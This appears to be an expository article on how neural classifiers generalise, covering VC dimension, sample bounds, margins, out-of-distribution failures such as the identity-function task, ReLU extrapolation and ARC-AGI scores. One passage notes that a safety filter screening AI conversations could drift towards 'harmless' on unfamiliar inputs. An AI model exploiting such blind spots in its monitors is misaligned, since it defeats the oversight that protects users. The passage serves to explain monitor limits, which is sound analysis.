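# How learned classifiers generalise beyond their training data, and what capacity and margin measures predict

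## What it means for a classifier to generalise

A classifier is a rule that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In supervised learning, a training program chooses the rule from a large class of candidates by comparing their outputs with examples that people have already labelled. The chosen rule generalises if it also correctly labels inputs outside those examples. Researchers in statistical learning theory have studied when this happens since about 1970, and their central results concern new inputs that come from the same source as the examples. Many classifiers are used under other conditions. For example, safety filters screen conversations with AI models for kinds of harm absent from the filters' training data.

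### A small network

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the running example of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. If each quality is scored from 0 to 1, each fruit is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane. A linear classifier, the simplest kind for such points, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs "tasty" when the result is positive. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b are adjustable numbers. The points where the result is zero form a straight line, with "tasty" on one side and "not tasty" on the other.

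A feed-forward network stacks such computations in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's output. Two units in the middle layer are enough for a rule that no single line can express, namely that a papaya tastes good when it is neither unripe nor overripe:

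- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.6)
- score for "tasty" = 2h₁ − 8h₂
- score for "not tasty" = 0.2

A papaya at (0.7, 0.6) gives h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0, so the classifier labels it "tasty", with a score of 0.6 against 0.2 for the other label. An overripe papaya at (0.9, 0.9) gives h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.2. Its "tasty" score is 0, which is lower than the other label's score, so the classifier doesn't label it "tasty".

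These weights are hand-picked, whereas training finds weights by gradient descent, starting from random values. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the labels. At each step, the program computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent uses only one example or a small batch at each step. The procedure is the same for the papaya network, which has twelve adjustable numbers, counting the ones set to zero, and for an image classifier, which may have many millions.

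### Training error, test error and the gap between them

The training error of a classifier h is the fraction of its training examples that it mislabels. Its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. A new example is a pair of an input x and a label y drawn from an assumed training distribution D, which determines how often each pair occurs, so the true error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y.

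Practitioners cannot compute the true error because they don't know D. They estimate it with the test error, which is the error on labelled examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. A lookup table that stores every training example and returns "not tasty" for everything else has a training error of zero and may have a very large gap.

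The estimate depends on every training and test example being drawn independently from the same D. Even then, the training sample can be misleading by chance. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of an island where 70% of the papayas are tasty but the buyer happens to try only bad ones. The rule "never tasty" fits that sample perfectly but is wrong 70% of the time. Guarantees therefore have two tolerances, an error ε that the user will accept and a probability δ of having drawn a misleading sample. A rule that meets both is called "probably approximately correct", which is the source of the name PAC learning for the framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

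Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs seen in training and those encountered in use. It may be mild, as when overripe fruit becomes more common late in the season, or it may introduce kinds of fruit that the sample never contained. Inputs from D are in-distribution, and inputs from any other source are out-of-distribution. A test set taken from the same collection as the training data measures only in-distribution error, however large the test set is.

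### Shattering and the VC dimension

When a rule fits its training examples, we have good reason to trust it only if the class of rules it came from could easily have failed to fit them. The capacity of a class is the variety of labellings it can produce. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible way of labelling those points, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

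Three points at the corners of a triangle in the plane have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and for each labelling some straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones. No set of four points has this property. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line can separate it from all three, because a side of a line that contains the three corners also contains everything between them. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral. If the two ends of one diagonal are positive and the two ends of the other are negative, no line can separate them, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. In n dimensions, with flat surfaces in place of lines, it is n + 1.

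In these cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class with a single parameter and infinite VC dimension. Each classifier in the class labels a number by whether a sine wave is positive at that point, and the parameter sets the wave's frequency.

Rohlfs (2022) gives the example of a spam filter in *Generalization in neural networks*. Fifty emails can be labelled in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a quadrillion, and each labelling could reflect some user's view of what is spam. A class of classifiers that shatters the fifty emails can produce every one of these labellings, so a perfect fit to one user's labels is no evidence about that user's fifty-first email. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a general version of this result. If a class shatters some set of 2m points, then for any learning algorithm that sees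 m examples, there is a distribution on which some rule in the class makes no errors but the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This is because the labels of the half it has seen carry no information about the labels of the other half.

### The classic sample bound

A finite VC dimension makes learning possible, and it also fixes the number of examples required. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, considered a class of VC dimension d that contains the rule generating the labels. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule from the class that fits all m training examples has a true error of at most ε, provided that

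m ≥ max( (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) ).

For a line in the plane, with a 5% error and a 1% chance of a misleading sample, this comes to about 3,850 examples. In words, the number of examples grows in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the tolerated error, apart from a logarithm. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that no algorithm can escape growth of order d/ε if it has to succeed on every distribution. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, then removed the leftover logarithm with an algorithm that takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples needed is

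(d + log(1/δ)) / ε.

If no rule in the class is perfect, the number of training examples needed scales with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Equivalently, with m training examples, the in-distribution generalisation gap is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ)) / m) for every rule in the class at once.

The proof of the bound is short when the class has finitely many rules. Each training example is an independent draw from D, so a rule with a true error above 5% misclassifies each one with probability above 0.05. It therefore classifies 100 examples correctly with probability below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In general, a rule with error above ε classifies all m examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Summing over a class of N rules, the probability that any such rule does so is at most N · e^(−εm), which drops to δ once m reaches log(N/δ)/ε. For an infinite class,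 the VC dimension d provides a substitute for N. When m > d + 1, the class can label m points in at most (em/d)^d different ways, far fewer than the 2^m possible labellings when m is large.

This argument requires training and future inputs to come from the same distribution. A mistake that is common among future inputs is then equally common among training inputs, so the training examples will probably expose it. Blumer and colleagues assumed that one fixed distribution both generates the examples and defines the error. This assumption is still standard. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) also make it in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, which tightens the bound on the number of training examples needed when labels follow a fixed rule outside the hypothesis class.

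### Margins

Capacity is a property of a whole class of rules, whereas a margin measures how much room one particular rule leaves around the data. For a linear classifier whose weight vector w has length 1, the distance from a point x to the boundary is |w · x + b|. If the classifier labels every training example correctly, its margin on the training set is the smallest of these distances. Many lines may separate the same tasty and untasty papayas, and a support vector machine, in its basic form, chooses the one with the largest margin.

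This choice can replace the dimension in the bound. Suppose that a margin of γ separates the labels over the entire distribution, and not only in the sample, with a boundary through the origin, and that no input is longer than ρ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the error of the support vector machine is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√(4(ρ/γ)² / m) + √(2 log(2/δ) / m).

The margin bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. A linear classifier on images with a million pixel values has a VC dimension of about a million, but a few thousand examples could suffice for it to generalise if the margin is wide enough. The bound depends on ρ/γ, the ratio of the size of the inputs to the margin, because multiplying all the inputs by ten would also multiply the margin by ten without making the problem any easier.

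For networks, "margin" has several meanings, and Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) complain in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that authors often use them interchangeably. The output margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. This seems to be the most common meaning, according to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024). For the papaya at (0.7, 0.6), the output margin is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The input margin is the distance from an example to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. The papaya network switches from "not tasty" to "tasty" where x₁ + x₂ = 1.1, so the input margin of the same fruit is 0.2/√2, or about 0.14.

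Doubling every weight and offset in the last layer raises the output margin from 0.4 to 0.8 but doesn't change the decisions or the input margin. An output margin therefore means little without some measure of the size of the weights. It is easy to read off, whereas finding the exact input margin of a large network is generally considered intractable. Mouton and colleagues start from a common approximation, which divides the difference between two scores by the rate at which that difference changes as the input moves. In the original papaya network the rate is 2√2, so the approximation gives 0.4/(2√2), or about 0.14. This matches the exact input margin because the scores are linear in that region.

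Margins can also be measured inside the network. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) treats the layers before a chosen point as a learned feature extractor and the layers after it as a classifier of those features, so each hidden layer has its own margin.

### One red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simple example of what the classic bound does not settle. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red. The rule "report the animal" fits the data, but so does "report the animal if the pixel is red, and the opposite animal if it is yellow". If cat and red are coded as 0, and dog and yellow as 1, the second rule is the exclusive or (XOR) of animal and pixel colour.

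| Image | Pixel | "Cat or dog" | "Cat or dog" XOR pixel colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | cat | cat |
| dog | red | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | dog | cat |

The two rules give the same output on every image in the training distribution, so they have the same training and test error, and more red-pixel images would not distinguish them. The sample bound holds for both because both have low error on D. But they disagree on every image with a yellow pixel, so if one is always right on those images, the other is always wrong. Their output margins on the training images can also be the same, since a network could compute the XOR rule with the same scores as a network computing the other rule whenever the pixel is red.

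Mouton and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose border pixels are black in every training image. The training labels therefore don't constrain how a network responds when one of those pixels is lit.

A preference for simpler rules does not necessarily exclude the XOR rule, because which rule is simpler depends on the terms used to express it. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, the made-up word "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, so every green emerald seen so far is also grue. To people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as their basic words, "green" would be the word that needs a date in its definition. In the same way, a network's weights might encode the XOR rule more simply than the plain one.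 Aaronson and colleagues, like probably everyone else, expect practical systems to cope with the red pixel, but they argue that the classic theory does not explain why. The explanation has to come from which of the fitting rules the training procedure favours, or from further assumptions about how the old and new distributions are related, which some more recent theorems supply.

Predicting a classifier's error on more of the same data is a different problem from predicting its error on different data. Rohlfs calls the first generalisation across samples and the second generalisation across distributions. Both problems are open for modern networks. Aaronson and colleagues note that the VC dimension of these networks is typically far too large for the classic bound to explain their success even in-distribution. A measure that predicts one kind of error well may not predict the other. Aaronson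 and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2024 survey data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested it on other Californians and on Texans. When they relaxed a penalty so that the classifier used about 700 columns of data instead of about 100, its accuracy (averaged over the two income classes) stayed near 87.6% on the other Californians but fell from 86.8% to 77.3% on Texans.

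## The identity function and other rules that networks fail to extend

Two rules can agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere, as in the red-pixel example. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, described a small case in which people extend one rule and trained networks extend the other. The task is to copy a binary number, which means learning the identity function, f(x) = x.

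Marcus, a cognitive scientist, trained feed-forward networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using one input and one output for each digit and ten hidden units. A network trained on all 1,024 patterns learned to copy them, but one trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on odd numbers. Given ten ones, it output nine ones followed by a zero. The networks still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers and the order of the examples. In informal tests with five digits, adults consistently expected 11111 to give 11111.

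The network had in effect learned to copy even numbers and to subtract one from odd numbers. This rule fits the training data perfectly, and Marcus calls it a reasonable induction, because the last digit of the output was never 1 in training. He objected to theories that explain human thought by networks of this kind and leave out any machinery for rules and variables. He defined the training space as the set of inputs whose feature values all occur in the training set, and argued that these networks cannot generalise outside it. An odd number lies outside because it has a 1 in the last position. The result is also relevant to classifiers, since each output unit makes its own yes-or-no decision about the whole input.

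### Why the last digit stays at zero

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a four-digit version, in which a typical network turns 1111 into 1110 and 0011 into 0010. The cause is easiest to see without a hidden layer. The unit for the last output digit then computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b,

and a logistic function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The output digit is 1 if that number is above 0.5, which happens when s is positive. After each training example, gradient descent adjusts every weight by

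change in wᵢ = learning rate × error signal × xᵢ,

where the error signal depends on the difference between the correct output and the actual one.

All eight even numbers have x₄ = 0, so the change in w₄ is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value, say 0.1. The correct last digit is 0 in all eight examples, so training lowers b and the other weights until s is well below zero for each of them. Suppose b ends at −4. For the input 0001, the score is −4 + 0.1 = −3.9, and the logistic function gives about 0.02, so the last digit comes out as 0. Copying the 1 would require w₄ above 4, but no training example raises it.

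Adding hidden layers does not solve the problem. The weights from the last input now go to hidden units, but they still never change. The weights into the last output do change, but their update contains no term for the other outputs' targets or weights. Training the other nine outputs to copy therefore does not help the last one do so.

A formula that Pedro Domingos introduced in 2020 also explains this failure. For a model trained by gradient descent in very small steps, the change in its output at a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example's influence depends on an inner product of two gradients, which measure how the outputs at the new input and at that example respond to changes in the weights. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to training on random batches. For the unit above,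 the gradient of the score is (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, 1). Since x₄ is 0 in every even number, the gradient at any even number has the same inner product with the gradient at 0001 as with the gradient at 0000. Training therefore changes the scores for 0001 and 0000 by the same amount, although their correct last digits differ.

Training a network on more examples of the same kind does not help it extend a rule, and training it on a different task may not help either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the ten-digit numbers, both odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers. The network did not extend the reversal to odd numbers, although it had already handled a 1 in the last position when copying.

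### Letters that never appeared in training

The zero-input explanation depends on how the inputs are encoded. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove a more general result, using two-letter words. Suppose that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones. Most people will immediately judge that YY is good and YZ is bad. Let D be the training data and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learning algorithm gives to the word w after training on D. Let τ be some transformation of words. The theorem has two conditions:

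1. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). Transforming both the training data and the new word leaves the rating unchanged.
2. τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training data as they were.

The proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The algorithm must therefore give w and τ(w) the same rating. In the example, let τ swap Y and Z when either is the second letter. No training word contains either letter, so the second condition holds. Since τ turns YY into YZ, an algorithm that meets the first condition cannot rate one as good and the other as bad.

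Whether a network meets the first condition depends on the encoding. In one-hot encoding, each letter is a list of 26 numbers with a single 1 in that letter's own position. Exchanging Y and Z therefore only exchanges two input positions, and a fully connected network has no systematic difference between positions because it draws all its starting weights from the same distribution. Brugiapaglia and colleagues extend this to every orthogonal transformation (one that preserves lengths and angles), provided that it also leaves the distribution of starting weights unchanged. Because the starting weights are random, the ratings of YY and YZ have the same distribution over many training runs but may differ by chance in a single run.

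They tested this with networks of one, two and three hidden layers. The training set consisted of the 24 doubled words from AA to XX and 48 random mismatched words. They repeated each experiment 40 times.

| Encoding | Code for one letter | Is exchanging Y and Z orthogonal? | Result on new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | one 1 and 25 zeros | yes | no sign of the rule |
| Haar | a random vector perpendicular to every other letter's | yes | no sign of the rule |
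| Distributed | three 1s in arbitrary positions | no | YY rated above YZ on average |

The Haar encoding shows that the failure can occur even when no input is always zero in training. Every number in a letter's code is typically non-zero, so every weight can change in training. But the code for Y is perpendicular to the codes of all the training letters, and under plain gradient descent the first layer's response to it never changes.

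In the distributed encoding, Y might share one of its 1s with C and another with M. Training on CC and MM then adjusts weights that the network also uses for YY. The theorem no longer applies, because the transformation that swaps Y and Z and leaves the other letters unchanged does not preserve lengths and angles. The networks still generalised only partially, and did not reliably rate YY as 1 and YZ as 0.

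Marcus argued in 1998 that distributed encodings could not be a general solution, because some new items will always contain a feature that no training item had. Brugiapaglia and colleagues cite a result that fits this argument. A network trained by Prickett, Traylor and Pater learned a pattern of repeated syllables and partly extended it to new syllables built from familiar features, but not to new feature values.

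### Structure that matches the rule

A designer can avoid the theorem by building in a reason to treat the new item like the old ones. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, mention copying operations and weight sharing as ways to do so. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested weight sharing on the identity task. They trained two kinds of network, neither with a hidden layer, on the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and averaged the results over 100 runs. Both learned the even numbers perfectly. The fully connected network copied only 12% of the odd numbers correctly, presumably when its random starting weights were favourable. The convolutional network, which applied the same small set of weights at every digit position, copied 100% of the odd numbers,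 because in learning to copy the first four digits it had also learned to copy the fifth.

The convolutional network can compute only some of the functions that the fully connected network can, so it has less capacity in the broad sense. The constraint helped because it excluded the rule "copy, but always end in 0" and kept the rule "copy"; lower capacity alone would not have been enough.

Mitchell and Bowers then tested networks on a task based on experiments with seven-month-old infants, who can tell the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga") from ABB ("ga ti ti") in syllables they have not heard before. With one-hot encoding, a fully connected network classified 45% of sequences of new words correctly, about chance. A network that shared its weights across words classified all of them correctly. The test set had only four sequences, but the shared weights explain the difference because they detect whether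 the same word occurs first and third, whichever word it is.

One objection is that the designers knew the rule and chose the sharing to suit it. In 1998 Marcus discussed a similar proposal, a device that moves along the number and passes each digit through a tiny network with one input and one output. He agreed that it would copy any number, but regarded it as an ordinary symbolic program ("for each digit, copy it") made from network parts. Mitchell and Bowers point out that convolution is a standard design and predates his challenge by almost two decades. They also note that their network has no variables and repeats the same detector for every word. This dispute is mainly about theories of the mind. The practical difficulty for someone who wants to use a classifier is that its designer has to know which items it should treat alike.

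Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, show what can happen when the built-in structure suits one task but not another. Their networks received a picture of a single coloured object and an instruction, and had to produce the resulting picture. In the Translate task the instruction was to shift the object in one of two directions, and in the Rotate task to turn it by 90 or 180 degrees. Shape, colour and action had two values each, giving eight combinations. With the two values written as 0 and 1, the training set contained 000, 100, 010 and 001. The combinations 110, 101 and 011 were at distance 1, since each differs from some training combination in one value, and 111 was at distance 2. The object's size and position varied at random throughout. An answer counted only if the whole picture was correct.

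A fully connected network (or multilayer perceptron), a convolutional network and a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, all solved new pictures of the trained combinations. At distance 1 on Translate, the transformer got about 40% right and the other two no more than 10%. When the convolutional network erred there, it usually drew the right object but moved it in the wrong direction, as if it had learned a fixed direction for each object. At distance 2, none of the three produced a correct picture on either task.

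These failures go beyond the one that Marcus described. Every shape, colour and action had occurred in training, so even the combination 111 lies inside his training space, where he left open how well networks would do. Sharing weights across positions did not prevent the convolutional network from failing, probably because the combination of object and action was new, not the position.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also built a network that copies pixels from the input picture to the output picture, with a built-in tendency to move whole rows and columns together. It reached 100% at distance 2 on Translate but failed at the same distance on Rotate, where rows and columns do not stay together in the same way. Even on Translate, its internal copying pattern grouped pixels by row and column rather than by object. They warn that high accuracy on one out-of-distribution test can come from an engineered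 preference that suits that test. They tested only five architectures, with about 4 to 6 million parameters in the main comparison, and did little tuning of the training settings.

### Far from the training data

Numerical inputs can lie at any distance from the training data, whereas a new digit or letter is either present or absent. How a network behaves far from the data depends partly on the nonlinear function in its units. The papaya network uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Far enough along any straight line from the origin, each ReLU unit either stays at zero or grows at a constant rate, so the network's output must eventually become linear too. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens quickly outside the range of the training data. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the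 slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with networks trained on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. The slope of the curve at x = 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. That line gives 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36, and 171 at x = 30, where the correct value is 900. Networks with sigmoid units level off because the units' outputs are bounded. In the paper's example, this happens at about 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. Networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, usually continue in straight lines on both sides.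 At x = 200, the paper's GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

A ReLU network can also extrapolate correctly. If the target is |x|, which consists of two straight lines, a network trained on an interval around zero continues it with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues therefore distinguish two conditions. The network must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must determine which representable function is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth do not determine the other forty-seven.

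Xu and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer ReLU networks learn a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. In the ideal case, 2d examples suffice for d inputs, with one example in each direction along each of d perpendicular axes. When they held one input constant during training, the error outside the training range became much larger. The identity function is linear, since each output equals one input, but Marcus's training data don't cover every direction. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so 512 even numbers do not determine how to copy an odd one. A misleading correlation, such as camels that appear only in deserts, can also leave directions uncovered.

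Linear continuation can make a classifier extremely confident. In the network from the previous section, an impossible papaya at (10, 10) scores −109.2 for "tasty" and 0.2 for "not tasty". At (20, 20), the score for "tasty" falls to −229.2. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1, gives "not tasty" a probability of practically 1 in both cases. In the opposite direction, at (−10, −10), both hidden units are at zero, so the scores depend only on the constants. They stay at 0 for "tasty" and 0.2 for "not tasty" however much further the input moves in that direction, which gives "not tasty" a probability of about 55%.

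Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, the predictions of large networks often move towards a constant, which is the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier with the usual loss function, this constant is the frequency of each label in the training data. They trained image and text models on eight datasets, tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, and measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small separate model could learn to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs.

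They traced the effect to the network's layers. Training aligns each layer's weights with the features of familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that align less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant offsets dominate the output. In trained networks, the combined offsets came close to the best constant prediction. If a safety filter trained mostly on harmless conversations behaved this way, it would drift towards "harmless" on the inputs least like its training data.

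The two findings apply under different conditions. Rocha and colleagues claim unbounded error only for networks that output an unrestricted number and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Their examples have a single input. The evidence that predictions tend towards a constant comes from networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. Most of these networks are classifiers, whose probabilities cannot grow without limit. Kang and colleagues found that the tendency does not hold for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are deliberately altered to cause an error, and they do not fully explain when to expect it.

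A drift towards the constant prediction also doesn't make a classifier decline to answer. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. A network trained to predict the reward of each option abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, because its constant prediction favoured abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, which is lower than the 0 for abstaining.

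### Large pretrained models

The strongest counter-evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, the system has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In the third, an agent has to discover by trial and error how an unfamiliar environment works and what its goal is. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5%, 93.8% and 97.72%. Weaker models are less consistent. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the second version but only 2.55% on the third.

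The software around a model also affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% when it can carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% when the software preserves its reasoning between requests.

These scores show that at least some neural networks can apply an abstract rule to new material. They also count against Marcus's broader forecast. In 2020 he doubted that more data and computing power would be enough, and he called for hybrid systems with explicit symbols. Rocha and colleagues still say that language models imitate the look of logic without its rules, but the studies they cite tested earlier models.

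Networks still fail to extend the identity function and similar rules, but under a narrower set of conditions. The network starts from random weights and learns a single task by gradient descent, from data in which some feature never varies or some combinations never occur. It has no built-in structure that links the new cases to the training cases, and the encoding gives them little in common.

A large pretrained model attempts an ARC puzzle under very different conditions. Its training has already adjusted the weights it uses for digits, colours and grids. The examples of the new rule are part of its input, so it doesn't normally have to learn the rule by changing its weights. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position of its input, and a reasoning model can test a guess against the examples before it answers. The scores do not show how much each of these contributes.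 Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also raise the possibility that networks trained on many related tasks have learned the distribution from which the test tasks come. It is much harder to establish which rules are new to a model trained on a large part of the internet than to check that none of the binary numbers in a training set ended in 1.

Many practical classifiers fall between these cases, because developers fine-tune a pretrained model on a limited set of labels. Marcus's reversal experiment did this on a small scale, and the network's earlier training on the last digit did not carry over to the new task. A modern model starts with much richer features, which may already connect the new cases to the old ones. If they do not, the new labels provide no evidence about a feature that never varies among the labelled examples.

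## Networks that fit random labels and the limits of counting capacity

To apply the classic sample bound to a neural network, one needs the VC dimension of the set of rules the network can compute with different weights. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, estimated it for networks of threshold units, which output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum. They wanted to know how large a network an engineer should train on a given number of examples.

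Baum and Haussler's upper bound comes from counting the labellings a network can produce. For m inputs and a network with N units and W weights, including offsets, each unit can split the inputs it receives in only a limited number of ways, and the splits made by earlier units fix what later units receive. Multiplying these numbers over all the units gives at most (Nem/W)^W labellings for the whole network, where e is about 2.718. At m = 2W · log₂(eN) this is less than 2^m, so the VC dimension is at most this value of m. For large networks with one hidden layer, Baum and Haussler also gave a lower bound of approximately W.

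They concluded that a network is almost certain to have an in-distribution error of at most ε if it correctly classifies all but a fraction ε/2 of m training examples, where

m ≥ (32W/ε) · ln(32N/ε).

For 1,000 weights, 50 units and a 10% error, this comes to about 3.1 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was too high. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. The neural network pioneer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it seemed to work fairly well.

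### Early tests on small networks

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro measured how quickly the error of small networks falls as the training set grows. In the "majority" task, the network received 50 binary inputs and had to output 1 if more than half of them were 1. In the "threshold" task, it received 50 real numbers between 0 and 1 and had to output 1 if their sum exceeded 25. The networks had no hidden layer, so the VC dimension was 51 in both tasks. Cohn and Tesauro trained twenty networks at each training set size from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, and tested each network on 2,048 new examples from the same distribution.

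On the majority task, the error fell exponentially, so each additional batch of the same number of examples cut it by about the same factor. On the threshold task, it fell roughly as 1/m, so halving the error took twice as many examples. The 1/m curve fitted the threshold results with an r² of 0.996, compared with 0.943 for an exponential.

Cohn and Tesauro then made both tasks harder by adding an exclusive or. The network had to output 1 when a final binary input disagreed with the majority or threshold result of the 25 other inputs. Networks with three hidden units learned these tasks from up to 1,000 examples. The curve for the real-valued version again followed 1/m. The curve for the binary version looked exponential, but they were more cautious here because part of it fell more slowly.

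All the error curves lay below the theoretical bounds, by very different amounts. The networks with three hidden units had 85 weights, counting offsets. With 85 as the VC dimension, the bound of Blumer and colleagues requires about 2,500 examples to guarantee an error below 100%. A tighter bound, from Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, was within a small constant factor of the real-valued results, though it may not strictly apply to networks trained by gradient descent. On the binary tasks, the error fell further below this bound as the training set grew.

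The network thus learned at different rates on binary and real inputs, even though its VC dimension was the same. A VC bound has to hold for the worst distribution, and the binary tasks were evidently far from the worst. Some theorists had proposed that exponential learning occurs when there is a gap between the perfect rule and the next best rule the network can compute. In a later article, *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) reported no evidence of such a gap.

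Results on real data were similar. Holden and Niranjan (1995), in *On the Practical Applicability of VC Dimension Bounds*, trained classifiers to recognise vowels from their formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. They found that newer bounds that took the training algorithm into account were much more useful than the early ones but still had significant shortcomings. Goldberg (1996), in *The Exact Sample Complexity of PAC-learning Problems with Unit VC Dimension*, summarised their finding more bluntly, saying that all the known upper bounds on sample size were too pessimistic.

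Kowalczyk and Ferra, in *Generalisation in Feedforward Networks*, calculated that the theorems put the number of examples needed in the worst case, for a 1% error and a 1% chance of failure, between 3 and 4,000 times the VC dimension. They cited an experiment on handprinted letters and digits in which a network reached its best generalisation with far fewer training examples than its VC dimension. One explanation they suggested is that the proofs of the lower bounds use distributions specially constructed to concentrate on a shattered set, which real data need not resemble. They derived a bound of about 6.9 times the VC dimension for better-behaved cases, but it rests on an assumption they called ad hoc.

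### A million weights and 50,000 images

Modern networks mostly use ReLU units or their relatives instead of threshold units. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension d of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers satisfies

c · WL · log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · WL · log W

for some constants c and C. In threshold networks, by contrast, the VC dimension grows as W log W, whatever the depth.

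A deeper network can store more labels in the same number of weights because it can read more binary digits from each weight. The binary number 0.1011, for example, can hold the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. In the construction that Bartlett and colleagues used for the lower bound, the first layer selects a weight according to the input. The later layers extract its digits, a few at a time, and output the one that is the label for that input.

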